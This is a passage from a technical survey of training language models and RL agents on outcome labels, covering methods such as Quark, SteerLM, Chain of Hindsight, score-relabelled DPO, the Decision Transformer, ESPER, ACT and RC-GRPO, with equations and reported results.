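$$\pi_n(y \mid x) \propto \mu(y \mid x)\, g(x,y)^n$$

This is the ideal result of RLHF with the reward $\log g$ and $\beta = 1/n$. Repetition therefore lets us adjust how strongly the model favours good responses, which a single good label does not. It also has the same danger as a low $\beta$, since the responses become less varied with every round and any error in the scores compounds.

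Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, used this loop to train GPT-2 to avoid toxic text, with a commercial toxicity classifier as the reward. After each round of sampling, they sorted all the responses collected so far by reward into five equal groups, gave each group its own token, and trained on every group equally often. They then sampled new responses under the token for the best group. Because they sorted the whole pool again each round, the top token marked the best responses so far rather than a fixed standard, and a response could drop out of the best group as better ones arrived.

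Their objective also keeps the model close to the original model $p_0$:

$$\max_\theta\; \log p_\theta(y \mid x, r_k) - \beta \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}, r_k)\big)$$

where $r_k$ is the token for group $k$. The original model comes first in this KL divergence, so the penalty grows when the new model stops producing words that the original found plausible.

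The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is according to a larger model, and lower values usually mean more fluent writing.

| | Toxic, test prompts | Perplexity | Toxic, story-writing prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 52.0% | 11.3 | 61.0% |
| PPO | 4.4% | 14.3 | 4.8% |
| Quark | 3.5% | 12.5 | 1.8% |

The classifier that supplied the reward also measured the results, which favours both trained models. Human raters saw less of a difference. On the test prompts, they judged Quark less toxic than PPO in 12% of comparisons and more toxic in another 12%, though they found Quark's text more fluent.

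When Lu and colleagues trained only on the best group, toxicity fell further, from 3.5% to 1.4%, but perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9 and the share of distinct two-word sequences dropped from 0.79 to 0.43. They suspect that the model overfitted to the few responses in that group. Training on the worse responses as well, under their own tokens, evidently helped to preserve fluency and variety. In another variation, they drew new samples from the original GPT-2 instead of the labelled model, and toxicity stayed at 18.3%.

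A second task bears on the negative gradient. GPT-2 tends to repeat itself, and unlikelihood training penalises repeated tokens directly.

| | Repeated two-word sequences | Human rating of overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.2% | 1.96 |
| Quark | 39.9% | 2.77 |
| Unlikelihood training | 24.1% | 3.00 |
| Both | 18.8% | 3.87 |

The penalty worked better than the labels in this case, where a program can identify the exact tokens at fault. Combining the two worked better than either alone, so a developer can both label bad text and penalise it.

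### How much a label can say

A model can lower its loss by using the label only as far as the label helps it predict the response. With ideal training, the saving is the mutual information between response and label, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. With $K$ possible labels it has an upper limit:

$$\text{loss without label} - \text{loss with label} = I(y; c \mid x) \leq \log K$$

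The limit is 0.69 for good and bad labels and 1.61 for five groups. In the example with A, B and C, the label lowers the loss from 1.03 to 0.86. A real response might have 300 tokens and a total loss of 300, and a good/bad label could lower that loss by at most 0.2%. This helps to explain why labels sometimes have little effect on a network's output. More detailed labels can raise the limit, but each format has its own problems.

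A special token for each quality level is the simplest choice. It can't be confused with ordinary text, and Lu and colleagues point out that a developer can delete the tokens for toxic groups before releasing a model. But a new token has no meaning at first, and the tokens don't indicate that group 4 lies between groups 3 and 5. A developer also can't ask for responses better than those in the top group.

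Writing the score as a number in the text, as in the experiment by Hu and colleagues, lets the model use what it has already learned about numbers and allows finer grades. Some of this precision is illusory, because a reward model's scores aren't reliable enough to separate a 1.3 from a 1.4. Neighbouring scores can also look unrelated as text, such as 4.9 and 5.0, which share no digits.

### Several attributes

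A single score mixes qualities that users may want separately, such as helpfulness and brevity. SteerLM, which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces it with a list of attributes and their levels. Developers first train a model on human annotations to predict the attributes, and use it to annotate larger datasets. They then train the language model to produce each response from the prompt and the attribute values. Optionally, they also sample new responses and train on those.

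*HelpSteer* (2023) applies the method to Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. A 13-billion-parameter model predicts nine attributes of each response, each on a scale from 0 to 4. These scores allow nearly two million combinations, but the training data has only roughly 50,000 examples, each used twice. Most combinations therefore never occur in training, and Llama 2 has to infer what, say, a very helpful but very short answer looks like from examples with only one of those qualities.

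A further weakness is that training never checks the model's own output. According to *HelpSteer2* (2024), the original method doesn't explicitly make responses match the requested attributes. Its revised version, SteerLM 2.0, samples several responses from the first model and computes a target for them with Bayes' rule:

$$P(y \mid a, x) \propto P(y \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, y)$$

In SteerLM 2.0, the attribute model gives the probability $P(a \mid x, y)$ that response $y$ has the attributes $a$. Training then reduces the KL divergence between the policy and a target distribution built from these probabilities. Ordinary conditional training would ideally reach the same distribution, but it never computes the target. SteerLM 2.0 is therefore more complex, but it directly checks whether responses have the requested attributes.

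*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports poor results for its own version of SteerLM, which was trained on dialogue, strayed far from the starting model and reached a very high perplexity. That version differed from the original in several ways, including the source of its annotations. *Steerable by Design* (2026), a study of adding labels during pretraining, still uses the format for comparison. Its SteerLM-style baseline is a 2.8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 361,018 conversations with attributes and levels in the prompt.

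### Feedback in sentences

A developer can label a response with a sentence about what is good or bad in it, which a language model can already interpret. Chain of Hindsight, a method from Liu and colleagues, turns ratings into phrases from fixed templates and puts several responses into one training text. For example, the text might contain a question, then "a bad answer" and the weaker response, then "a good answer" and the better one. The model predicts the better response with the weaker one in its context, so it trains directly on the contrast. When the model is used, the developer supplies only the positive phrase.

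This arrangement needs at least two responses to each prompt, so it loses one of the main advantages of conditional training, which is that a single labelled response is enough. The responses are often similar, so the model can learn to copy the first. Liu and colleagues discourage this by randomly hiding up to 5% of the earlier tokens.

They started from open models such as the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and hired 75 people to compare outputs. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each side won. The rest were ties.

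| Chain of Hindsight against | Summaries: won | Summaries: lost | Dialogue: won | Dialogue: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 57.5 | 19.9 | 49.5 | 15.2 |
| Fine-tuning on good responses | 44.0 | 28.2 | 39.4 | 19.1 |
| Conditional training, one label | 42.3 | 29.6 | 36.8 | 22.1 |
| RLHF with PPO | 45.3 | 30.8 | 36.9 | 23.4 |
| Unlikelihood training | 61.7 | 21.4 | 56.0 | 13.9 |

Chain of Hindsight won by similar margins against RLHF and against conditional training with one label, so those two methods probably performed about equally well. Its margin over unlikelihood training was larger than its margin over the starting model, so penalising whole responses seems to have made the model worse, whereas penalising repeated tokens worked in *Quark*.

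The wording of the feedback contributed little to the benefit of Chain of Hindsight. When the researchers compared full phrases with plain good and bad labels, raters saw no difference in about three-quarters of cases and preferred the phrases only slightly in the rest. Most of the benefit must have come from something else, perhaps showing the responses together. The smallest models did slightly worse with Chain of Hindsight than with ordinary fine-tuning, and its advantage appeared only in larger models.

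A fixed template gives little information about a particular response. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* has GPT-3.5-Turbo comment on each dialogue response and trains a model on the comments. The resulting model stayed close to the starting model, unlike the paper's version of SteerLM, with a perplexity similar to DPO's. Luo and colleagues train what they call a feedback-conditional policy in two stages. The model first learns from a fixed set of responses and comments, as described earlier. It then writes new responses given a request for positive feedback, receives new comments on them and trains again. This second stage resembles the loop in *Quark*, with comments in place of quality tokens.

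A comment can also reveal too much, such as the correct answer to a mathematics problem. The model can then copy the answer from the comment during training and learn nothing that helps when a later request contains only general praise.

Some methods train a model to act on criticism, whereas Luo and colleagues train it to produce a response that fits a description. In the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a typical training example consists of a prompt, a critique of a first attempt, and a revised response. The survey warns that models trained on feedback may learn to follow critiques even when they are mistaken.

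### Relabelling pairs for DPO

Labels can also go into the prompts of a method that does lower probabilities. Zhang and colleagues do this to protect good responses that lost a comparison narrowly. They keep the DPO loss but add a requested score $g$ to the prompt and redefine the reward as closeness to that request:

$$R(x, y, g) = -\big(g - r(x,y)\big)^2$$

Each pair then produces two training examples. With scores of 9 and 8, they look like this:

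| Requested score | Reward for the 9 | Reward for the 8 | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | −1 | the 9 |
| 8 | −1 | 0 | the 8 |

The response rejected in the original comparison is preferred in the second, so DPO lowers its probability when the prompt specifies a score of 9 and raises it when the prompt specifies a score of 8. When using the trained model, the developer specifies a score of 10.

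This design also gives the model a strong reason to read the label. If it treats both requests alike, the gap $\Delta$ between the two responses is the same in both examples, and their combined loss is

$$-\log \sigma(\beta\Delta) - \log \sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

If a model doesn't distinguish the requests, its loss is at least 1.39, a minimum reached at $\Delta = 0$, where training has changed nothing. A model that does distinguish them can bring the loss close to zero. In ordinary conditional training, ignoring the label raises the loss very little.

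Zhang and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had scored the responses from 1 to 10. The table gives win rates in percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for response length.

| | Before training | DPO | DPO with requested scores | Same, half the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 20.9 | 21.5 | 31.2 | 29.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B-It | 49.2 | 50.7 | 59.3 | 53.1 |

Relabelling doubles the number of examples, so the last column is the fairer comparison with DPO. It still shows an improvement. These gains are in an automatic judge's ratings of the answers. The average score on six academic benchmarks differed from plain DPO's by less than one point for all five models tested, and was lower for one of them.

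In the test set, DPO made good rejected responses, those scoring above 5, much less likely in Qwen2-7B, while the new method kept them only slightly below their original probability. The new method still has a negative gradient, however. When the prompt specifies a score of 9, the loss pushes down the probability of a response that scored 8 as hard as it would for one that scored 1, because it uses only the order of the two rewards.

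Labels for the rejected responses mattered most when the scores were unreliable. In a test with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a small reward model, plain DPO reached 41.8%. Requesting only the preferred responses' scores raised this to 44.7%, and requesting the rejected responses' scores as well raised it to 48.2%. With a stronger reward model, the preferred responses' scores alone gave 48.7%. A developer without scores can compute them from a model trained with DPO, using the change in each response's log-probability. On Qwen2-7B, this gave a win rate of 32.6% and worked at least as well as using GPT-4's scores.

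In the paper, plain conditional training with OpenChat's source labels lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate from 22.9% to 17.5%. Zhang and colleagues' best version, conditioned on five separate attributes, reached 56.6%. The training responses may explain part of this gap, but the result suggests that imitating labelled responses can damage a model that is already well trained.

### Goals and risk levels as inputs

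Work from 2026 puts other kinds of request into the model's input and trains with reinforcement learning. Each request states an aim, and the reward depends on how well a new response meets it. No recorded response is labelled with the request, so a response that meets every aim fairly well gets a fairly good reward whatever the request. The model can end up giving the same response to every request.

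Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Policy Optimization*, had this problem on a maze task. A route earned separate rewards for reaching the exit, collecting gold, collecting diamonds and avoiding lava. They told Qwen3-4B how much weight each reward had and trained it with GRPO to maximise the weighted sum. The trained model ignored the weights. Its best score in three attempts was 0.205, whether they requested one fixed weighting or random ones. Three more attempts did not improve it because the model kept producing equivalent routes. The untrained model had scored 0.341 in three attempts, and ordinary GRPO without weights in the prompt scored 0.432.

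The paper's own method, which trains the model to write several different answers at once, reached 0.512. The conditioned model was only a baseline, tested on one task, and more tuning might have helped it. Even so, its failure shows that putting a goal in the prompt doesn't by itself make a model produce responses that meet it.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, had more success with a risk level. Ordinary RLHF maximises the average reward, so many good responses can make up for a rare disaster. Their objective averages only the worst share $\alpha$ of the responses to each prompt:

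$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \mathbb{E}\big[Z \mid Z \leq \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z)\big]$$

where $Z$ is the reward and $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z)$ the level below which a share $\alpha$ of the rewards falls. If nine of ten responses score 9 and one scores −10, the average is 7.1, but the worst half averages 5.2 and the worst tenth −10. A small $\alpha$ makes training concentrate on the disaster.

A single adjustable model was trained at five risk levels between 0.1 and 0.9 and tested at four levels in between. The main experiments used Pythia-70M, which is very small by current standards. On a safety task where higher scores are safer, the adjustable model scored 8.54 at risk level $\alpha = 0.2$ and 9.19 at $\alpha = 0.8$. Separate models trained for those levels with an earlier method scored 8.58 and 9.21, so the adjustable model could replace them with almost no loss in score.

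It is less clear that the task needed an adjustable model. A model trained only for $\alpha = 0.1$ scored 8.48 and 9.14 at the same two levels. The setting mattered more for writing positive film reviews, where the adjustable model scored 0.90 at $\alpha = 0.8$ and the fixed model scored 0.79, but that difference is smaller than the reported standard deviations of around 0.2.

Control also depended on where the request entered the network. Using the risk level to mix several small sets of extra attention parameters, which added about 1% to the model's size, gave stronger control than writing it in the prompt. The upside-down reinforcement learning agents described earlier showed a similar pattern.

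### Use by developers

At least one developer reported in 2025 that it had trained a model on outcome labels. The model, described in a paper by Amin and colleagues, is π∗0.6, which controls robots. For language models, the developer accounts discussed here are older and come from NVIDIA, which published the experiment by Hu and colleagues and the work on SteerLM in 2023 and 2024. These accounts don't show whether the companies behind current chatbots train on such labels.

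## Return-to-go in tasks of many steps

A chatbot's answer usually gets one score, but a game or a robot task can give rewards at several stages, so a label written at the start goes out of date. For example, an agent asked for a return of 8 that has already earned 2 needs only 6 more. The Decision Transformer therefore gives the model a new label at every step.

### How the Decision Transformer works

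Chen and colleagues write each record as a sequence of returns-to-go, states and actions:

$$\hat{R}_1, s_1, a_1, \hat{R}_2, s_2, a_2, \dots, \hat{R}_T, s_T, a_T$$

The network reads the last $K$ steps, which make $3K$ inputs, and predicts each action from everything up to the current state. Only the actions count in the loss:

$$L = -\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid \hat{R}_{\leq t}, s_{\leq t}, a_{<t})$$

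For continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, squared error replaces the log-probability. Training the network to also predict states and returns didn't improve its performance.

During training, the return-to-go is a fact about the rest of the record. At use nobody knows the future, so the developer sets a target, and the program subtracts each reward as it arrives. Here is a three-step run with a target of 8:

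| | Return-to-go given to the model | Reward received |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Step 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Step 3 | 6 | 5 |
| End | 1 | |

If an agent starts with a target of 8 and earns 7, the remaining 1 is its shortfall. A loss raises the target, so an agent that starts with a target of 10 and immediately loses 10 then has a target of 20, which may be higher than any return in the training data.

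In some video games, the network scored much higher when its input included several past steps. With only the current step as input, its score on Breakout fell from 267.5 to 73.9. Chen and colleagues suggest that the history helps the network identify which of the many policies in the data it is imitating.

Other versions change the label. *RvS* (2021) uses the average reward over the remaining steps, counting up to the maximum length of an episode even if the record ended early. Otherwise, a robot that earned 1 point a step and fell over after 10 of 100 steps would get the same label as one that kept going. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows a list of returns, one for each objective, so that a developer can request a value for each.

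### One response and many turns

A language model's response is also a sequence of actions, one per token. If a reward model scores the finished response at 4, the rewards are 0 for every token except the last, which gets 4. The return-to-go is then 4 at every token, because every reward subtracted before the end is 0. A single label at the start therefore gives the model the same information, so the Decision Transformer's loss becomes the conditional training loss from earlier sections.

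If an agent that searches, runs programs and edits files over many turns earns a reward for each turn, its label has to change along the way. If only the final result counts, a single label is still enough, but tool responses come between the agent's actions, and some may depend on chance. A single label is also coarse, because if an agent makes nine correct tool calls and then deletes the wrong file, all ten calls carry the label for failure.

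### Results on simulated robots and games

Chen and colleagues mainly compared their method with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which learns from a fixed dataset how much return to expect from each action. Methods of this kind, called value methods here, work backwards, calculating the value of an action as its reward plus the value of the state it leads to. CQL deliberately keeps its estimates low, because a policy that chooses actions with high estimated values will also choose actions whose values are overestimated.

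On D4RL, a benchmark of recorded data from simulated robots, a score of 100 matches an expert policy. Across nine datasets of running and hopping robots, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 and CQL 63.9. However, CQL did better on four of the nine, and two of the others account for three-quarters of the gap between the averages. Both contain the training history of a partly trained agent, so they mix poor early attempts with better later ones.

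The Key-to-Door task tests whether a method can connect an action with a much later reward. The agent starts in a room with a key, passes through an empty room, and earns a reward at a door in a third room, but only if it picked up the key. All the training records came from random actions.

| Success rate | 1,000 records | 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 71.8% | 94.6% |
| Filtered fine-tuning on successes | 69.9% | 95.1% |
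| CQL | 13.1% | 13.3% |
| Imitation of all records | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Random actions | 3.1% | 3.1% |

CQL has to pass the value of the key back through every step in between, and it mostly failed, whereas the return-to-go links the first step directly to the final result. For the same reason, the Decision Transformer performed well when Chen and colleagues withheld all rewards until the end of an episode. It scored between 61 and 107 on three datasets for a hopping robot, while CQL's scores dropped from a range of 49 to 111 to a range of 2 to 9.

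### Labels compared with filtering

The Key-to-Door result shows that a model can learn a good policy from very poor data, but it doesn't show that the failures helped. Only about 3% of random attempts succeed, yet filtered fine-tuning did as well as the Decision Transformer by training only on those successes, roughly 30 of the 1,000 records.

The D4RL results are similar. Chen and colleagues trained an imitator on the best 10% of the data and compared it with the Decision Transformer on eight datasets. They report averages of 56.7 for filtering and 56.1 for the Decision Transformer, although the eight scores they list for the Decision Transformer average 54.9. Either way, the two methods performed about equally well. Many of these datasets contain a million steps, so a tenth still leaves plenty to imitate.

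On Atari video games, "Decision Transformer" used only 1% of a large collection of recorded play, or 500,000 steps, and the result was very different. Scores are scaled so that 100 matches a professional player.

| | Decision Transformer | Best 10% | Best 40% | All data, no label | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 28.5 | 108.2 | 138.9 | 211.1 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 2.5 | 72.7 | 85.2 | 111.9 |
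| Qbert | 15.4 | 6.6 | 11.8 | 17.3 | 104.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

Filtering did worst when it was strictest, so these models needed more examples even if the examples were mediocre. On Breakout the Decision Transformer also scored nearly twice as much as imitation of all the data, with the same network, data and training apart from the label. But the Breakout score varied a lot between the three training runs, with a standard deviation of 97.5, and the label made no clear difference on Qbert and Seaquest.

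Poor records therefore seem to help when good ones are too few to teach the basics, such as how to keep the ball in play. This fits the theory described earlier, in which labelling can beat filtering only when data are limited. Filtering also has to be tuned, because the best share of records to keep varied between datasets, and a developer can find it only by testing the trained policies.

### When a good outcome was luck

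Robot simulators and Atari games are almost entirely predictable, so an action sequence that worked once will usually work again. Many other tasks are not like this. Suppose a safe action always pays 5, while a gamble pays 10 with a probability of 0.2 and otherwise loses 10. The dataset has 100 records, half of each kind:

| | Records | Return of 10 | Return of 5 | Return of −10 | Average return |
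|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 5 |
| Gamble | 50 | 10 | 0 | 40 | −6 |

Every record with a return of 10 is a gamble, so a model asked for a return of 10 always gambles and earns −6 on average. The 40 losing gambles don't correct this, because they carry a different label. Filtering for the best 10% of records would also produce a model that always gambles. Imitating all the data without labels would earn −0.5 on average.

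A developer who requested 5 would get the safe action every time. But developers don't generally know which returns depend on luck, and the same return can come from a safe action or from a risky one that happened to go well. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) uses a task in which one action always gives a return of 1, while another gives 1 half of the time but averages −2.5. If both actions are equally common in the data, a third of the records with a return of 1 come from the bad action. A model asked for 1 therefore takes the bad action a third of the time and gets an average return of −0.17, however much data it is trained on.

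They also tested two games involving chance. In Connect Four, the opponent left the rightmost column unblocked 20% of the time, and some of the recorded games came from a player who kept dropping pieces there. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, the agent earned 1 for making a 128 tile. The best possible average is 1 in all three tasks.

| | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
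| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Paster and colleagues propose a fix called ESPER, described below. They report the Decision Transformer's best result on Connect Four as 0.2 in their text but 0.80 in their table, so its exact score is uncertain. On one task, the Decision Transformer did not improve when they increased the data from 5% to 100% of five million steps.

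A label for success does less harm than a label for a high return, provided that success is what the developer actually wants. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that a policy conditioned exactly on success never has a lower success rate than the policy that produced the data. If $V(s)$ is the recorded policy's chance of success from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ its chance after action $a$, then the relative improvement from that state is at least

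$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}_a\,[Q(s,a)]}{V(s)^2}$$

with the variance taken over the recorded policy's own choice of action. This extends the single-prompt formula given earlier to tasks of many steps. Russo shows that it also equals the size of the change in the policy at that state, in a measure called the chi-squared divergence. A developer can therefore estimate the gain by comparing the old and new policies on the successful records, without running any new attempts.

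The improvement can be tiny. In Russo's example, two actions are equally common and succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Conditioning on success raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, while always choosing the better action would raise it to 50.5%.

How well a model asked for success seems to do depends on what it is compared with. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, a good action succeeds 90% of the time but makes up only 10% of the data, while a bad one succeeds 10% of the time and makes up the other 90%. Each accounts for 9 successes in 100 records, so the model picks either with equal probability and succeeds half of the time. Brandfonbrener and colleagues compare this with the possible 90%, which is far higher, but it is also nearly three times the 18% success rate in the data.

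Russo's guarantee doesn't solve the problem with the gamble. If a developer defines success as a return of at least 10, the success rate rises from 10% to 20%, as the theorem guarantees, but the average return falls from −0.5 to −6. Russo warns that setting a threshold on returns can make the chosen measure improve more while still working against the real goal.

Luck matters less when a language model writes a single response, because the tokens it chooses fully determine the text. The rating may still be noisy, but Russo's guarantee holds if the label marks only success or failure. Once the model talks to a user, searches the web or calls a tool that sometimes fails, part of the record is outside its control.

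### When return conditioning succeeds

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give three conditions under which an ideal model earns about what the developer requests. Some records from each starting state must have earned the requested return, the task must be nearly free of chance, and the target must fall by each reward received. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the average shortfall is at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

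where $\epsilon$ is the chance that a step turns out differently from usual, $\alpha$ is the share of records from the starting state that earned the requested return, and $H$ is the number of steps.

If the task involves no randomness, $\epsilon$ is zero and the agent earns exactly the return the developer requested. In a 10-step task with $\epsilon = 0.001$, the shortfall is at most 1.2 if a tenth of the records earned the requested return. A rarer return is more likely to have come from luck, and if only one in a hundred records earned it, the limit rises to 10.2, which is more than the highest possible return and makes the guarantee useless.

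Limited data cause a second problem, even in a task with no randomness. In another of their examples, a good first action lets the agent earn 1 per step, but the recorded policy takes the rewarded action only a tenth of the time. After a bad first action, the agent can earn only 0.5 per step, but the recorded policy takes the rewarded action half the time. A return of 3 is about 16 times as likely after the bad action, so requesting 3 favours the bad action. Only returns above $H/2$ indicate the good action, and with 20 steps fewer than one record in ten billion would have such a return.

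A value method needs far less data here because the data doesn't have to include a complete good record. The method can learn separately that each rewarded action adds 1 to the return, then calculate that repeating it is best. Return conditioning uses only the totals of complete records, so it depends heavily on how good the best records are.

The researchers found the same weakness with neural networks. A simulated object moved at random around a plane with a goal in the middle. When the object lost a point for every step inside a ring around the goal, almost any path that reached the goal had a negative return, and the return-conditioned models never learned to achieve a positive one. When the reward instead rose gradually towards the goal, the models did well, though not as well as the best value method.

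On most of the D4RL datasets tested, newer value methods beat the Decision Transformer, most clearly in mazes where the recorded behaviour was very random. This qualifies its earlier lead over CQL, an older method, which was measured on different datasets. The Decision Transformer did best with 25 human demonstrations of a robot hand handling a pen. The demonstrations were good but not perfect, and there were too few for some value methods to train reliably. With 5,000 expert records of the same task, the value methods caught up.

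### Joining the good parts of different records

Suppose that in some records the agent starts at A and always fails, either because it goes to a dead end or because it goes to B and makes the wrong move there. In others it starts at C, goes to B and reaches the goal for a reward of 1. The data contain everything an agent needs to get from A to the goal, since it can go to B as in the first group and then continue as in the second. Reinforcement learning researchers call combining parts of different records in this way stitching.

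If the developer requests a return of 1 at A, a return-conditioned model has no example to follow, because every record from A earned 0. If the developer requests 0, the model goes to B half of the time and then makes the wrong move. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that changing the request to 1 on arrival at B gives a success rate of at most 50%, and only if the model ignores how it reached B. The Decision Transformer uses the history as input, however, and there is no record that began at A, passed through B and then succeeded.

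Their experiments support this. In one maze, the records from the start headed towards a region where other records showed the way to the goal. A simple network without history did almost as well as value methods, while the Decision Transformer failed completely. History was a handicap here, although it had helped a lot on Breakout. But the simple network succeeded only because the recorded behaviour initially went the right way. When the researchers added records that turned in the wrong direction, it failed too.

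Chen and colleagues report an apparent counterexample, in which a Decision Transformer trained on random walks through a small graph could generate the shortest paths. But their model also generated the return-to-go at each node, favouring the highest possible value, instead of subtracting rewards from one initial target. Random walks also visit every part of a small graph in many orders, so good continuations are much easier to find in the data.

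### Repairs

ESPER changes the labels so that they no longer reflect luck. First, a network sorts the records into groups. Its training rewards groups that help to predict the agent's actions and penalises those that help to predict how the environment responds. The penalty discourages a group of only winning gambles, for example, because knowing the group would reveal the gamble's result. ESPER then calculates the average return of each group and trains an ordinary return-conditioned model with those averages as the labels.

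In the gamble example, all 50 gambles would fall into one group with the label −6 and the safe actions into another with the label 5, so the highest label now belongs to the better action. Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a model can reliably achieve a requested outcome only if the label is independent of chance in this sense. But the method needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and its two competing training goals can make it sensitive to settings.

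Averaging doesn't join records. To do that, *ACT* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reintroduces learned values. It trains networks to estimate the expected returns $Q(s,a)$ and $V(s)$, labels each step with the advantage, and trains a transformer to predict the action from the history and this label. Another network estimates the highest advantage available in each state, and the transformer receives this estimate as the requested outcome when it is used.

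A setting controls whether $V$ describes the average recorded behaviour or something close to the best behaviour in the data. With the second choice, the values in the two invented examples would be:

| State | Action | $Q$ | $V$ | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the gambling task | Safe action | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the gambling task | Gamble | −6 | 5 | −11 |
| A | Go to B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
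| A | Go to the dead end | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| B | Right move | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | Wrong move | 0 | 1 | −1 |

When asked for the highest advantage in each state, the model now chooses the safe action, and it goes from A through B to the goal. The step from A to B gets a good label even though every record that contains it failed, because the label depends on the value of B rather than on what happened next in those records.

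Advantage labels also work with incomplete records. Gao and colleagues found that the Decision Transformer performed far worse when they cut the records into pieces of 50 or 15 steps, because calculating the return-to-go requires the rewards from the rest of the episode. They report that their method clearly beat other sequence models and matched the best value methods, including on tasks involving chance and delayed rewards.

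This repair makes the method less simple than the original. The labels are only as accurate as the value estimates, which the Key-to-Door results show can be badly wrong when the reward comes late. Gao and colleagues therefore offer a second way of calculating advantages, which mixes learned values with recorded rewards. If it uses only recorded rewards, the label is the return-to-go minus a baseline, and luck affects it again.

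Two papers from 2026 change the architecture. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* feeds the return-to-go into the network from outside the main sequence, and *Decision Titan* adds a longer-term memory. Neither change would by itself remove luck from the labels, and the maze experiments give some reason to doubt that more memory would help the model join records.

### Tool-using language agents

*RC-GRPO* (Zhong, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models that complete tasks, such as moving files or resolving support tickets, by calling tools over several turns. An attempt succeeds only if it makes all the required calls and leaves the system in the correct final state. Because the reward is either 1 or 0 and comes at the end, one fixed token for high or low reward replaces the changing return-to-go.

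The first stage is ordinary conditional training on equal numbers of successes and failures. The successes are the benchmark's own solutions, and the failures come from attempts by Qwen2.5-7B. In the second stage, the model makes five attempts at each task, each starting with one of the two tokens chosen at random, and learns from them with GRPO.

The random tokens address a weakness of GRPO, which learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward. A model trained only on correct solutions tends to repeat itself, so this happens often. Asking for some bad attempts keeps the results mixed. If a share $p$ of the attempts gets the high-reward token, and the success rates under the two tokens differ by $d$, the expected variance of the rewards in a group of $G$ attempts is at least

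$$\frac{G-1}{G}\,p(1-p)\,d^2$$

With five attempts, equal shares and a difference of 0.6, this is 0.072. For a model without tokens that succeeds 98% of the time, the expected variance is only 0.016. The difference between the tokens may not last, because GRPO rewards success under both and so trains the model to succeed even when given the low-reward token.

The table gives the share of 80 test tasks that each model completed, in percent.

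| First stage | Second stage | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 11.25 | 0.00 |
| Successes only | GRPO | 48.75 | 35.00 |
| Successes only | GRPO with tokens | 46.25 | 35.00 |
| Labelled successes and failures | GRPO | 73.75 | 46.25 |
| Labelled successes and failures | GRPO with tokens | 85.00 | 48.75 |

Most of the improvement came from the labelled first stage, which raised Qwen's score by 25 points and Llama's by 11.25 when ordinary GRPO followed. Adding tokens in the second stage let Qwen solve nine more tasks but Llama only two more. The tokens didn't help without the labelled first stage, presumably because the models had never learned what the tokens meant.

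It isn't clear how much the failures contributed to these gains, because the labelled first stage also involved five times as much training. It used twice as many records and went through them five times instead of twice. Zhong and colleagues don't report how the models performed after that stage alone, or after the same amount of training on successes. The failures also came from Qwen itself, which may be one reason why Qwen benefited more than Llama.

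The experiment hardly tests how well the method works when outcomes depend partly on luck, since the file systems and other services are simulated and probably respond the same way each time.

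## Choosing the outcome to ask for and checking that the model responds

The user of a model trained on labelled responses has to choose which label to ask for. This is easy if the only labels are good and bad. If the labels are numerical, the user can ask for any value on a scale, including values that no recorded response received, and asking for the highest value doesn't always give the best result. With some models, the requested label also has no effect on the output.

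### Common, rare and unseen values

Requesting a value that is common in the data is safe because the model has trained on many examples of it, but those examples are only of ordinary quality. Requesting a value at the top of the range targets the best responses, but there are fewer examples, and a larger share of them may owe their high label to luck or a rater's mistake. There are no examples above the range, so the result of requesting a value there depends on how the network extends what it learned from lower values.

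Kumar and colleagues requested an advantage one standard deviation above the average. If advantages follow a normal distribution, about one example in six exceeds that level. Chen and colleagues suggest an expert-level return as a possible target for the Decision Transformer. Some of their datasets come from a policy that scores about a third as well as an expert, so this target could be well above any return in those datasets. Hu and colleagues requested a score of 5.0, which was also higher than most of the scores in their training data.

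In *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, Zhou and Levine (2026) used advantages as labels and tested the effect of requesting high ones on simulated robots. On six tasks, where the data was 10,000 to 30,000 steps, mostly from near-expert demonstrations, success dropped sharply at high requests. The decline was milder on most of 20 other tasks, which each had a million steps of more varied behaviour, but it was sharp on the longest task, a puzzle. Zhou and Levine suspect that the high values lay outside the training data. Good demonstrations may make this more likely, because few actions in them are much better than the rest.

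### Matching a level and maximising

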